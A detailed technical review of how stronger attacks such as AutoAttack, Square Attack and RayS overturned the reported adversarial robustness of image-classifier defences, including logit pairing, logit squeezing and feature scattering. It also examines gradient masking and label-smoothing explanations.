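Mosbach and colleagues ran a second re-test because Engstrom and colleagues had not examined CLP or logit squeezing, had tested only the version of ALP without adversarial images in the classification loss, and had used one model on one dataset. Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and also tested an ALP model that Kannan and colleagues had pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet.

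The networks were a LeNet for MNIST, a ResNet20-v2 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50-v2 for Tiny ImageNet. The group trained its own models from scratch so that the effects of pretraining would not be mistaken for those of the pairing loss. All tests used 1,000 random test images, with a perturbation budget of 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets. The CIFAR-10 budget is twice the usual one, which partly explains why even adversarially trained models score so low there. The attacks were untargeted on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and targeted on Tiny ImageNet.

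They first searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starting points and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded. The three attacks in the next table were:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline attack | 40 steps of 2.55/255, one run | 10 steps of 2/255, one run |
| Longer attack | 200 steps of 50/255, one run | 400 steps of 4/255, one run |
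| Strongest attack | Longer attack, 10,000 runs | Longer attack, 100 runs |

The accuracy of the models without adversarial images in the classification loss fell at each stage:

| Dataset | Model | Baseline attack | Longer attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CLP | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLP | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
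| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CLP | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Released ALP model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |

On MNIST, restarts lowered accuracy about as much as the longer attack with larger steps did. Logit squeezing lost 31.6 points to the longer attack and another 34 to the restarts. On the colour datasets, most of the drop came from the longer attack with larger steps, which took the released ALP model from 31.8% to 10.0% in a single run. Without restarts, an evaluator would have found most of the problem on the colour datasets but would still have measured 39% accuracy for logit squeezing on MNIST.

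CLP barely looked robust on CIFAR-10 even under the baseline attack, where its accuracy was 2.8%. Its clean accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary network. Kannan and colleagues had reported CLP results only on MNIST and SVHN.

### Gradient-free attacks on the same models

The strongest MNIST attack was extremely compute-intensive. Its 10,000 runs of 200 steps add up to two million gradient steps for an image that survives them all. Mosbach and colleagues also tried a gradient-free attack, which exposed the problem only partly. They used SPSA, the gradient-estimating attack of Uesato and colleagues, with 8,192 samples at each of 200 steps. A single run left CLP with 44.8% accuracy on MNIST and logit squeezing with 54.1%. Both figures are lower than under baseline PGD but far above the 4.1% and 5.0% that PGD reached with restarts.

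*Square Attack* (2019), the paper that introduced the random-search attack later included in AutoAttack, returned to the same CLP and squeezing models, which Mosbach and colleagues had made public. One run with at most 20,000 queries per image did roughly what 10,000 runs of PGD had done on MNIST:

| Model | Strongest PGD | Square Attack | Bandits | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP, MNIST | 4.1% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% |
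| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 5.0% | 2.6% | 37.3% | 65.7% |
| CLP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% | 7.2% | 27.7% | 13.2% |

Bandits and SignHunter are two other black-box attacks. On MNIST, SignHunter did barely better than the baseline PGD attack, so an evaluation that used it as the only gradient-free check would have seemed to confirm the original claims. Square Attack beat the strongest PGD attack on one of the four models. These results independently confirm that CLP and logit squeezing remove very few adversarial examples.

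### ALP combined with adversarial training

The case for ALP itself is stronger. Mosbach and colleagues trained ALP models with the classification loss on clean images only, on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images, or on adversarial images only. All three versions run PGD throughout training because the pairing term requires adversarial copies of the images. The pairing weight was 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on the other datasets.

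Each cell in the next table shows accuracy without ALP, then with it. The Tiny ImageNet models were trained on attacks targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability and tested on attacks targeting random classes.

| Dataset | Adversarial share of classification loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under strongest attack | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.2% → 98.5% | 0.0% → 88.9% | +88.9 |
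| MNIST | Half | 99.1% → 98.3% | 88.2% → 89.9% | +1.7 |
| MNIST | Full | 98.9% → 98.4% | 88.0% → 85.7% | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 83.0% → 71.5% | 0.0% → 10.7% | +10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half | 73.8% → 70.4% | 7.3% → 10.5% | +3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full | 65.7% → 65.7% | 6.7% → 6.4% | −0.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 53.0% → 53.5% | 0.4% → 0.8% | +0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half | 46.3% → 45.2% | 9.4% → 13.5% | +4.1 |
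| Tiny ImageNet | Full | 41.2% → 37.0% | 16.3% → 16.5% | +0.2 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ALP with no adversarial images in the classification loss did about as well as adversarial training or better. An ordinary network scores zero under the same attacks, so this robustness came from the pairing term alone. On most MNIST images, the network withstood an attack with 10,000 restarts. CLP and logit squeezing were far less robust. The obvious difference is that ALP, unlike the other two, uses adversarial images during training.

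When training mixed clean and adversarial images, ALP improved accuracy under attack on all three datasets. When training used only adversarial images, ALP lowered that accuracy on MNIST, changed it little on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The pairing term may mostly compensate for the clean half of the batch by putting more weight on the attacked copies. The Tiny ImageNet results fit this explanation, because the mixture with ALP (13.5%) still did worse than training on adversarial images alone (16.3%). The CIFAR-10 results fit it less well, because the mixture with ALP beat purely adversarial training by 3.8 points under attack and also had higher clean accuracy.

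For someone choosing a method, the most useful comparison is between the best model with ALP and the best without it. On these figures, ALP's advantage is 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on Tiny ImageNet. The original ImageNet claim was an advantage of 24 points. (The text of the paper attributes the 1.7-point gain on MNIST to the model without adversarial images in its classification loss, but the table shows that it belongs to the mixture. The other model's advantage over the best adversarially trained one is 0.7 points.)

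ALP's measured effect also depends on the attack's target. When Mosbach and colleagues aimed the test attacks at the least likely class on Tiny ImageNet, ALP raised the mixture's accuracy from 13.3% to 17.4%, a gain of the same size as before. For training on adversarial images alone, ALP lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 19.7%, instead of raising it by 0.2 points as in the table.

### Testing the two objections

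One of the two objections from Engstrom and colleagues was that ALP leaves attacked images out of the classification loss. This is a correct description of the objective, but how much it matters in practice seems to depend on the dataset. In these experiments, leaving the attacked images out reduced ALP's score to 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet (an appendix table gives 0.3% for a model with the same description) but did no harm on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

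To test the objection to targeted training attacks, Mosbach and colleagues trained further Tiny ImageNet models on untargeted attacks. The cells give clean accuracy followed by accuracy under the strongest attack with random targets:

| Classification loss | Targeted training attacks | Untargeted training attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Half adversarial, no ALP | 46.3%, 9.4% | 54.7%, 17.9% |
| Half adversarial, with ALP | 45.2%, 13.5% | 37.4%, 20.1% |
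| Fully adversarial, no ALP | 41.2%, 16.3% | 19.6%, 12.5% |

In the first row, switching to untargeted attacks raised accuracy under attack by 8.5 points, about twice what ALP added to the targeted version, and raised clean accuracy by 8.4 points. The first two rows support Mosbach and colleagues' conclusion that their results confirm the objection, but the third does not. With a fully adversarial loss, clean accuracy fell to 19.6%, probably because the untargeted attack was too strong for the network to learn from.

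ALP looks less attractive when the baseline is also trained with the better attack. ALP still raised accuracy under attack from 17.9% to 20.1%, the highest of any Tiny ImageNet model in the random-target tests, but clean accuracy dropped by 17.3 points, a tradeoff few people would accept. A smaller pairing weight might have given a better tradeoff, but all the Tiny ImageNet models with ALP used a weight of 0.5.

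### Whether ALP's gain is real

Mosbach and colleagues declined to say whether ALP's advantage over adversarial training is genuine, because they had no useful lower bound on these models' accuracy and had seen that logit pairing can distort the loss surface and make PGD fail. An ALP model that scores three points higher than its baseline may have fewer adversarial examples, or it may have just as many that are harder for PGD to find.

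The way the gain changes with the strength of the attack offers a clue. If ALP merely slowed PGD down, its advantage should shrink as the attack gets more steps and restarts. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from ALP's under the weakest and strongest attacks gives:

| Adversarial share | Dataset | ALP's gain, baseline attack | ALP's gain, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | MNIST | +1.6 | +1.7 |
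| Half | CIFAR-10 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Half | Tiny ImageNet | +1.2 | +4.1 |
| Full | MNIST | +1.4 | −2.3 |
| Full | CIFAR-10 | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| Full | Tiny ImageNet | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Under the stronger attacks, ALP's gain did not shrink on any dataset when the model was trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, which is mild evidence that the gain is real. The gain disappeared for purely adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Someone who had run only the baseline attack would have concluded that ALP helps in both cases.

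Sampling error is another reason for caution, since 0.2 points on 1,000 test images is two images. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 to 1.4 points in the three mixture comparisons. The gains on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are two to three times the standard error, but the gain on MNIST is only slightly larger than it. The tables also don't show the spread over repeated training runs, so a lucky run could account for part of any of these differences.

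The PGD attacks in these tests also all followed the classification loss, and a model can resist attacks on that loss while remaining weak against attacks on another. *Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports this pattern for its own ResNet-18, trained with ALP on CIFAR-10. The model scored 51.8% under PGD but 29.7% under a Carlini–Wagner attack. MART, another variant of adversarial training, scored 55.4% and 46.3% under the same two attacks. The 22-point gap for ALP, compared with nine points for MART, suggests that PGD seriously overstated the ALP model's robustness. Combining ALP with any of four other training techniques raised its Carlini–Wagner score to at most 33.1%.

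Other retrained versions had different results. On MNIST, *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020) found ALP within one point of TRADES under every attack it tried, including PGD and Carlini–Wagner. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) ran AutoAttack and found ALP 24 points below the paper's own method. TRADES with a low weight on its robustness term was 18 points below that method, so ALP did worse than even a weakly regularised version of its main successor. Both papers propose competing methods, which gave little reason to tune ALP carefully, so the AutoAttack result is weaker evidence against ALP than it looks.

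### Steadier predictions under ordinary disturbances

ALP may have a use outside security. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) tested a publicly available Tiny ImageNet model fine-tuned with ALP, apparently the one whose accuracy under attack Mosbach and colleagues reduced to 3.6%. It applied small changes in noise, blur, weather effects and digital processing, not chosen by an attacker, and measured how often the model's prediction flipped. ALP reduced the flip rate by a relative 41%. A second measure, which tracks changes in the model's five highest-ranked classes, fell by 40%.

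The benchmark paper described it as rare for a method to help against so many kinds of disturbance, and argued that ALP's failure against attackers was not a decisive reason to dismiss it. Stability Training had pursued the same goal in 2016 with random noise instead of PGD. A developer mainly worried about poor cameras or bad weather could reasonably try ALP, as long as they don't cite the result as evidence of security.

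## What stronger attacks did to feature scattering

Zhang and Wang released their CIFAR-10 model, so other groups could attack the network itself instead of a reconstruction. Its clean accuracy is 89.98%, which matches the 90.0% in their paper. The paper reported 60.6% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced this to 36.64%, lower than plain adversarial training achieves.

### What the NeurIPS reviewers noticed

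All three reviewers of *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* noticed that a black-box attack was more effective than the white-box attacks. Adversarial examples built against an undefended network reduced the model's accuracy to 59.7%, while the best white-box attack, CW-100, reduced it to 60.6%. One reviewer pointed out that such transferred examples are usually very weak against a robust model. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 86% accuracy against them.

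The same reviewer found the eight-point gap between PGD-100 and CW-100 suspicious, because the two losses normally give similar results after 100 steps. Another objected that accuracy was still falling as the number of steps grew, and that the paper did not test a gradient-free attack. The third found that Zhang and Wang had handled restarts incorrectly, reporting the lowest accuracy of five separate evaluations instead of taking the worst case for each image.

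Zhang and Wang replied that the numbers they had entered as black-box results were a mistake and came from a white-box evaluation. They added stronger attacks, convergence plots and one gradient-free attack, and promised to release their code. One reviewer raised the score from 5 to 7, partly because of that promise, but found it concerning that nobody had caught the error before submission. A second reviewer, who had leaned towards rejection, now recommended acceptance. The third kept the same score on condition that they released the code.

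The correction explained the black-box anomaly but was weak evidence against gradient masking, since transfer from an undefended network is a weak attack. The gap between the two losses remained. One reviewer thought the added gradient-free attack was too weak and recommended the one by Uesato and colleagues. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer accepted the paper but still asked for more gradient-free attacks and a corrected restart count.

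Those two requests might not have exposed the problem, and the gap between the losses was a better clue. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran PGD on the released model with 100 steps and five restarts, and its accuracy was still 69.35%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 59.12%, almost exactly what the feature scattering paper had reported.

### AutoAttack's result, attack by attack

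Croce and Hein tested the feature scattering model and an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues at the same budget of 8/255. They also ran untargeted versions of two of the attacks, with five restarts each, to see how much targeting each wrong class separately helped.

| Attack | Feature scattering | Adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 89.98% | 87.14% | +2.84 |
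| APGD-CE | 64.42% | 44.75% | +19.67 |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 53.10% | +6.02 |
| Untargeted APGD-DLR | 48.96% | 46.03% | +2.93 |
| Untargeted FAB | 40.84% | 45.41% | −4.57 |
| Targeted FAB | 38.48% | 44.75% | −6.27 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 37.29% | 44.28% | −6.99 |
| AutoAttack (all four standard attacks) | 36.64% | 44.04% | −7.40 |

Which defence looks better depends on the attack. Feature scattering leads adversarial training by almost 20 points under the cross-entropy attack but trails it by more than seven under AutoAttack. Its accuracy varies by 28 points across the attacks, while that of adversarial training varies by nine, or by only two without Square Attack.

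Switching from cross-entropy to the untargeted DLR loss lowered feature scattering's accuracy by 15.5 points, although the DLR attack also used more restarts. Targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowered it by another 11.7 points. The targeted attack takes 900 steps per image and the untargeted one takes 500, but the extra steps can't explain much of the second drop, because the same change lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 1.75 points.

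Almost all of the damage came from a single attack. Targeted APGD-DLR alone came within 0.65 points of the combined result.

If the original 60.6% and AutoAttack's 36.64% refer to the same test images, at least 39% of the images that the network classified correctly under CW-100 had adversarial examples within the budget. The original evaluation seriously overestimated robustness, but feature scattering did not collapse as clean logit pairing and logit squeezing had. An ordinary network scores about zero under such attacks, so feature scattering did make the network more resistant to the attacks in this test, though less than plain adversarial training did.

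The comparison is imperfectly controlled, because the adversarially trained network has 34 layers and the feature scattering network has 28, but size probably doesn't explain the difference. A ResNet-18, which is smaller than either, kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with the one-step method of Wong and colleagues, though its clean accuracy was lower, at 83.34%. Croce and Hein also observe that larger networks were not consistently more robust across the defences they tested.

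Stronger attacks didn't change feature scattering's advantage in clean accuracy, which is measured without an attack. A developer could accept 7.4 points less robustness in exchange for 2.8 points more clean accuracy, but other methods in the same tests achieved better combinations of the two. A model by Kumari and colleagues, who adversarially train a network's hidden layers as well as its output, had 87.80% clean accuracy and 49.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is 2.2 points less clean accuracy than feature scattering and 12.5 points more robustness.

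The lower score also undermines Zhang and Wang's ablations, which used only PGD-100 and CW-100. Both attacks badly overestimated the final model's robustness, so optimal transport's apparent advantage of ten points or more over identity and uniform matching may not be real. AutoAttack scores for the models with those two kinds of matching would help settle this.

### Three related defences

Three other defences lost their apparent lead over adversarial training in the same tests:

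- **Adversarial interpolation** generates altered images together with altered labels, and trains on the pairs.
- **Bilateral adversarial training** runs an attack on the images and also perturbs the labels.
- **Sensible adversarial training** stops attacking a training image once its loss passes a threshold, for example when the probability of the correct class has fallen to 0.7.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | APGD-CE | Square Attack | Targeted APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
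|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 59.12% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 66.88% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.51% | 57.23% | 56.64% | 61.30% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 64.22% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

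The four newer defences had all seemed to beat adversarial training on both clean accuracy and robustness. Under AutoAttack, they all fell below it by 7 to 15 points. A second bilateral model fell even further, from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The sensible training model has the same architecture as the adversarially trained network, which is further evidence that network size does not explain the difference.

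APGD-CE came within about four points of every reported figure in the table, so testing only with cross-entropy attacks would have seemed to confirm all the original claims, as would testing only with Square Attack. Two quite different attacks can therefore give similar results and both greatly overestimate robustness.

### What the recipes share

Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training, which all have Haichao Zhang as an author, soften the training labels. Ma and colleagues suspected this label softening and tested it separately. They trained the same 34-layer network with and without label smoothing of 0.5, the setting Zhang and Wang had used. They then attacked both versions with PGD and with margin decomposition, a stronger attack of their own.

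| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by 11 points for the ordinary network and 6 for the adversarially trained one, but neither network became more robust under the stronger attack. Label smoothing alone can therefore produce a false gain. This is clearest in the first two rows, where the true robust accuracy is zero with or without smoothing.

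Smoothing does not explain the whole gap between the two attacks. With adversarial training, it produced a gap of under seven points, whereas the gap for feature scattering was 27 points (69.35% and 42.16%). Smoothing and feature scattering may reinforce each other. In Zhang and Wang's own experiments, feature scattering scored 35.3% under PGD-100 without smoothing and 68.4% with heavy smoothing. The smoothed model scored 36.64% under AutoAttack, close to the PGD-100 score without smoothing, which suggests that most of the gain from smoothing was not robustness. The comparison is not conclusive, since AutoAttack would probably have lowered the unsmoothed model's score as well.

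Sensible adversarial training fits the pattern less well because it does not change the labels. Ma and colleagues argue that stopping each attack at a fixed probability also pushes the network towards a particular pattern of outputs and has a similar effect on the gradients. They support this with the model's results but, unlike with smoothing, did not isolate the effect in a controlled test.

### Aiming at each class in turn

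Other groups attacked the same model with methods that AutoAttack does not include. Multi-targeted PGD, from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), runs PGD once for each wrong class $t$, each time maximising $z_t - z_y$, the gap between that class's logit and the correct class's logit.

The paper explains the advantage with a model that has one input and three classes. Suppose class 0 is correct. Moving the input to the right raises class 1 relative to class 0, but never enough to overtake it within the budget. Moving the input to the left lets class 2 overtake class 0. An untargeted attack follows whichever wrong class is ahead, so if it starts on the right, it moves towards class 1 and gets stuck. With two random starts, it succeeds 75% of the time. An attack that targets each wrong class in a separate run always succeeds.

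Ma and colleagues measured 43.37% accuracy for feature scattering under multi-targeted PGD, compared with 69.35% under ordinary PGD. Targeting classes separately was therefore enough to remove 26 points, without a new loss such as DLR. The same attack was much less effective on adversarial interpolation, which kept 66.30% accuracy, whereas targeted APGD-DLR left only 37.53%. The loss may not be the only reason for the difference between the two attacks, because the multi-targeted attack used a fixed step of 0.8/255, while APGD starts with steps of 16/255 and shrinks them.

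The margin decomposition attack optimizes only one term of the margin loss for its first 20 steps, either raising the highest wrong logit or lowering the correct one, and then optimizes the full loss for 80 steps. The untargeted version reduced the feature scattering model's accuracy to 42.16%, and the targeted version reduced it to 36.72%. Replacing two of AutoAttack's attacks with these two versions reduced it to 36.25%, the lowest figure in the study. The study's own adversarially trained network scored 44.45% under the same combination.

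### An attack that sees only the label

*RayS* (2020) introduced an attack that needs only the model's predicted label, so it can't fail because of misleading gradients or a poorly chosen loss. It picks a direction in which every pixel value moves either up or down by the same amount, and finds how far the image must move before the label changes. Then it reverses the direction for a block of pixels. If the label no longer changes at the current best distance, the attack discards the reversal after a single query. Otherwise it searches for a shorter distance. The blocks get smaller as the search goes on.

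The tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, up to 40,000 queries for each and a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255.

| Defence | PGD-100 | CW-100 | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
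| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

Against adversarial training and TRADES, RayS was slightly weaker than the white-box attacks, as expected of an attack with so little information. Against the other three defences, it was at least ten points stronger than any other attack in the table. This is clear evidence of gradient masking that does not depend on AutoAttack or on any attack that uses the model's gradients.

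RayS also measures the distance from each image to the nearest misclassified input it can find. The average distance was 0.030 for feature scattering, 0.038 for adversarial training and 0.040 for TRADES. Only the feature scattering average falls within the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

Label-only attacks don't always reveal that a defense is weaker than it looks. Feature scattering kept 70.0% accuracy under HSJA, an older label-only attack, which is about the same as under PGD, and 87.1% under SignOPT. An evaluator who wanted a gradient-free check in 2019 could easily have picked an attack that missed the weakness.

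### Attacks through the hidden layers

In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) attacked the features inside the network. They froze the defended model, trained a small extra classifier on the activations of one hidden layer, and followed gradients from a mixture of that classifier's logits and the model's own. They suspected that a defence might flatten the loss at the output while leaving the hidden layers easy to disturb. Feature scattering could plausibly have this weakness, because its matching distance uses only the logits.

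The full attack reduced the accuracy of feature scattering to 35.94%, adversarial interpolation to 35.14% and sensible training to 33.33%. These results are 0.7 to 1.3 points lower than AutoAttack's. For TRADES, the difference was only 0.14 points. AutoAttack had therefore missed a few more adversarial examples on these three defences than on TRADES, but it had already revealed nearly all of the drop in their accuracy.

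*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) gives 36.31% for feature scattering and 36.21% for adversarial interpolation. Several strong attacks from different groups all end close to 36%, so the feature scattering model's true robustness is probably not far below that figure, although each result is only an upper bound.

### Scores that depend on who ran the attack

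Attacks with the same name differed widely in strength. Zhang and Wang's CW attack left feature scattering with 60.6% accuracy, the version in *RayS* left 54.8%, and Ma and colleagues' version left 69.56%. Scores labelled PGD ranged from 54.63% in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* to 72.8% for a 20-step attack in *RayS*. Differences in the test images and the budget explain some of this, but ranges of 15 and 18 points are too wide for those to be the main cause. A paper that compares its own defence with feature scattering can make the older method look strong or weak by choosing among these settings.

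Weak attacks continued to make feature scattering look robust after Croce and Hein published their results. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compared feature scattering with two forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and rated it the most robust of the three, although it had ranked below both under AutoAttack. Feature scattering kept substantial accuracy even at large budgets, which is one of the usual signs that an attack is failing.

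### Zhang and Wang's position

On their project page, Zhang and Wang argue that the black-box and white-box results together rule out gradient masking as the source of the gain. Later attacks contradict this for the CIFAR-10 model, because a gradient-free attack found many adversarial examples that PGD and CW had missed. The page does not discuss AutoAttack, and they do not seem to have published a reply to it. As they had promised, they released the code and a trained model, which is why so many groups could check the claim.

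All the retests used CIFAR-10, so feature scattering's reported accuracies on SVHN and CIFAR-100 still come only from PGD and CW attacks. The CIFAR-100 result is especially suspect because the gap between its accuracies under the two attack losses was almost twice the gap that had worried the reviewers on CIFAR-10.

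## Why pairing can hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks

PGD missed many adversarial examples that other attacks found in models trained with clean logit pairing (CLP), logit squeezing and feature scattering. Researchers have offered several explanations: the logits shrink, the network adapts to a weak training attack, the loss surface becomes uneven, or label smoothing points the attack in the wrong direction. The evidence is strongest for label smoothing, because several groups have added it to otherwise unchanged training runs and seen PGD fail. The evidence for ALP itself is less direct.

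### Shrinking the logits

The pairing loss measures an absolute distance, so a network can reduce it by making all its logits smaller. In the earlier three-class example, the clean logits are (4, 1, 0), the adversarial logits are (1, 3, 0) and the squared distance is 13. Multiplying both sets by 0.1 cuts the distance to 0.13, but the network still classifies the clean image correctly and the adversarial copy incorrectly.

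Shrinking doesn't change how far an attacker has to move the image either. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimate the smallest successful perturbation by treating the network as linear near the image:

$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1},$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $k$ a wrong one. Multiplying every logit by 0.1 divides both the top and the bottom by ten. For the three-pixel linear model in the first section, the estimate is 0.7/9 before shrinking and 0.07/0.9 after it, or about 0.078 both times.

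Cross-entropy resists the shrinking, because small logits leave the correct class with a low probability. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen factor a common scale γ out of the logits and show that the pairing loss always pushes γ towards zero unless the two sets of logits already match. To see where the two losses balance, take the version of ALP that uses only clean images in its classification loss. If the logits keep their proportions and only γ can change, the total loss is

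$$\log\big(1+e^{-3\gamma}+e^{-4\gamma}\big) + 13\lambda\gamma^2 .$$

| Pairing weight λ | Best scale γ | Squared distance | Clean probability of correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 11.7 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The network misclassifies the adversarial copy in every row. The table shows only the effect of shrinking the logits, but a real network can also change their proportions, which ALP is meant to encourage.

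Including the adversarial copy in the classification loss would not stop the shrinking in this example. The network misclassifies the copy, and lower confidence in a wrong answer also reduces cross-entropy, from 2.17 at full scale towards 1.10 as γ approaches zero. However, cross-entropy on the copy also falls when the correct logit rises above the others, which rescaling cannot achieve.

ALP shrinks logits in practice. Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that ALP reduced the variance of its logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing to ordinary adversarial training, without pairing, recovered slightly more than half of ALP's improvement under ten-step PGD. Adding squeezing to ALP lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, probably because ALP already shrank the logits enough.

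Expanding the squared distance shows where the squeezing comes from:

$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b .$$

In the example, this is 17 + 10 − 14 = 13. The first two terms penalise the size of the logits, and only the last compares the clean image with its copy.

These experiments isolate how much smaller logits contribute to ALP's PGD score. They don't establish that smaller logits hide adversarial examples, because the extra accuracy could come from real robustness, masking or both.

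### Adapting to the training attack

ALP compares each clean image with only one other point in the allowed region, the one the training attack finds. If their logits become close, training may have removed the adversarial examples near the image, or the attack may have stopped finding them.

The first section described a network of the second kind, which had bent its loss surface so that a one-step attack failed. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. If $x_{\text{FGSM}}$ is the image that the fast gradient sign method produces, the loss is low there but high elsewhere:

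$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x') .$$

Training cannot tell this from real robustness, because the training loss contains only the left-hand side.

Their measurements on ImageNet show that the network trained on one-step attacks had made the attack itself worse, beyond learning to recognise its output. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations averaged 0.13 in an ordinary Inception-v3 and 0.02 in the adversarially trained network. The average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not simply gone flat. Even undefended networks easily classified the images that the attack now produced.

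The pairing term could fail in the same way. If the training attack barely changes the logits, the pairing loss is small even if other perturbations in the allowed region would change them a lot. Mosbach and colleagues trained a Tiny ImageNet model that fits this description, using ALP with only clean images in the classification loss and a training attack of ten steps of 2/255. Its accuracy was 17.2% under a test attack with the same number and size of steps, but 2.0% under 400 steps of 4/255.

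Adaptation would produce that drop, but a longer attack is also stronger against a network that has not adapted. A cleaner test would vary only the number of steps in ALP's training attack. Neither of the 2018 re-tests did this, so adaptation remains a plausible explanation for ALP's inflated scores, though there is direct evidence for it in one-step adversarial training.

Feature scattering trains with a single attack step, but adapting to that step also doesn't explain why long attacks fail against it. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on a one-step attack, and it was only 1.5% accurate under an iterative attack. Feature scattering scored nearly 70% under 100-step PGD, so some other part of its training must have contributed.

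### Uneven loss surfaces

PGD climbs the loss surface, so it can get stuck on a small peak while a higher one lies elsewhere in the allowed region. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images for the released ImageNet ALP model and for an undefended network, with one axis following the sign of the gradient and the other a random direction. The ALP model's surface was sometimes "bumpier" and dipped near the original image.

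They also tracked the loss during attacks on a single image. The targeted and untargeted attacks both needed more steps against the ALP model, but they succeeded. Attacks on the other images also generally took longer to converge.

Mosbach and colleagues made similar plots along two random directions and found that a plot's appearance was only loosely related to the model's robustness. CLP on MNIST produced many local peaks, and a longer attack with larger steps and many restarts removed nearly all of its measured robustness. ALP on MNIST, trained with only clean images in the classification loss, had a peak at the clean image itself. Yet that model withstood 10,000 restarts on almost nine in ten images. The same kind of ALP model on CIFAR-10 had a surface that looked easy to climb, and restarts lowered its accuracy by only one point.

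Their histograms are better evidence because they record what the attack achieved. For individual MNIST test images, they ran PGD against the CLP model 10,000 times and plotted each run's final loss. A loss above −ln(0.1), about 2.3, guarantees an error because the correct class then has a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine must have more than 10%. For some images, PGD reached a loss this high only from a good starting point, which ten or so restarts could easily miss.

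The success of *Square Attack* against the same CLP and squeezing models supports this explanation. Its random search changes whole squares of pixels at once and can move them from one end of the allowed range to the other, so it is less likely to get stuck on a small peak.

A smooth loss plot is weak evidence that a model's gradients are useful to an attacker. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss of a logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 model around eight images, saw no distortion and took this as a sign that the model was not masking gradients. The same model's accuracy under PGD fell by almost nine points when they increased the attack from 20 steps to 1,000. A plot covers only two directions in a 3,072-dimensional input space, and in another of their plots the loss barely changed along a random direction but changed a lot along the adversarial one.

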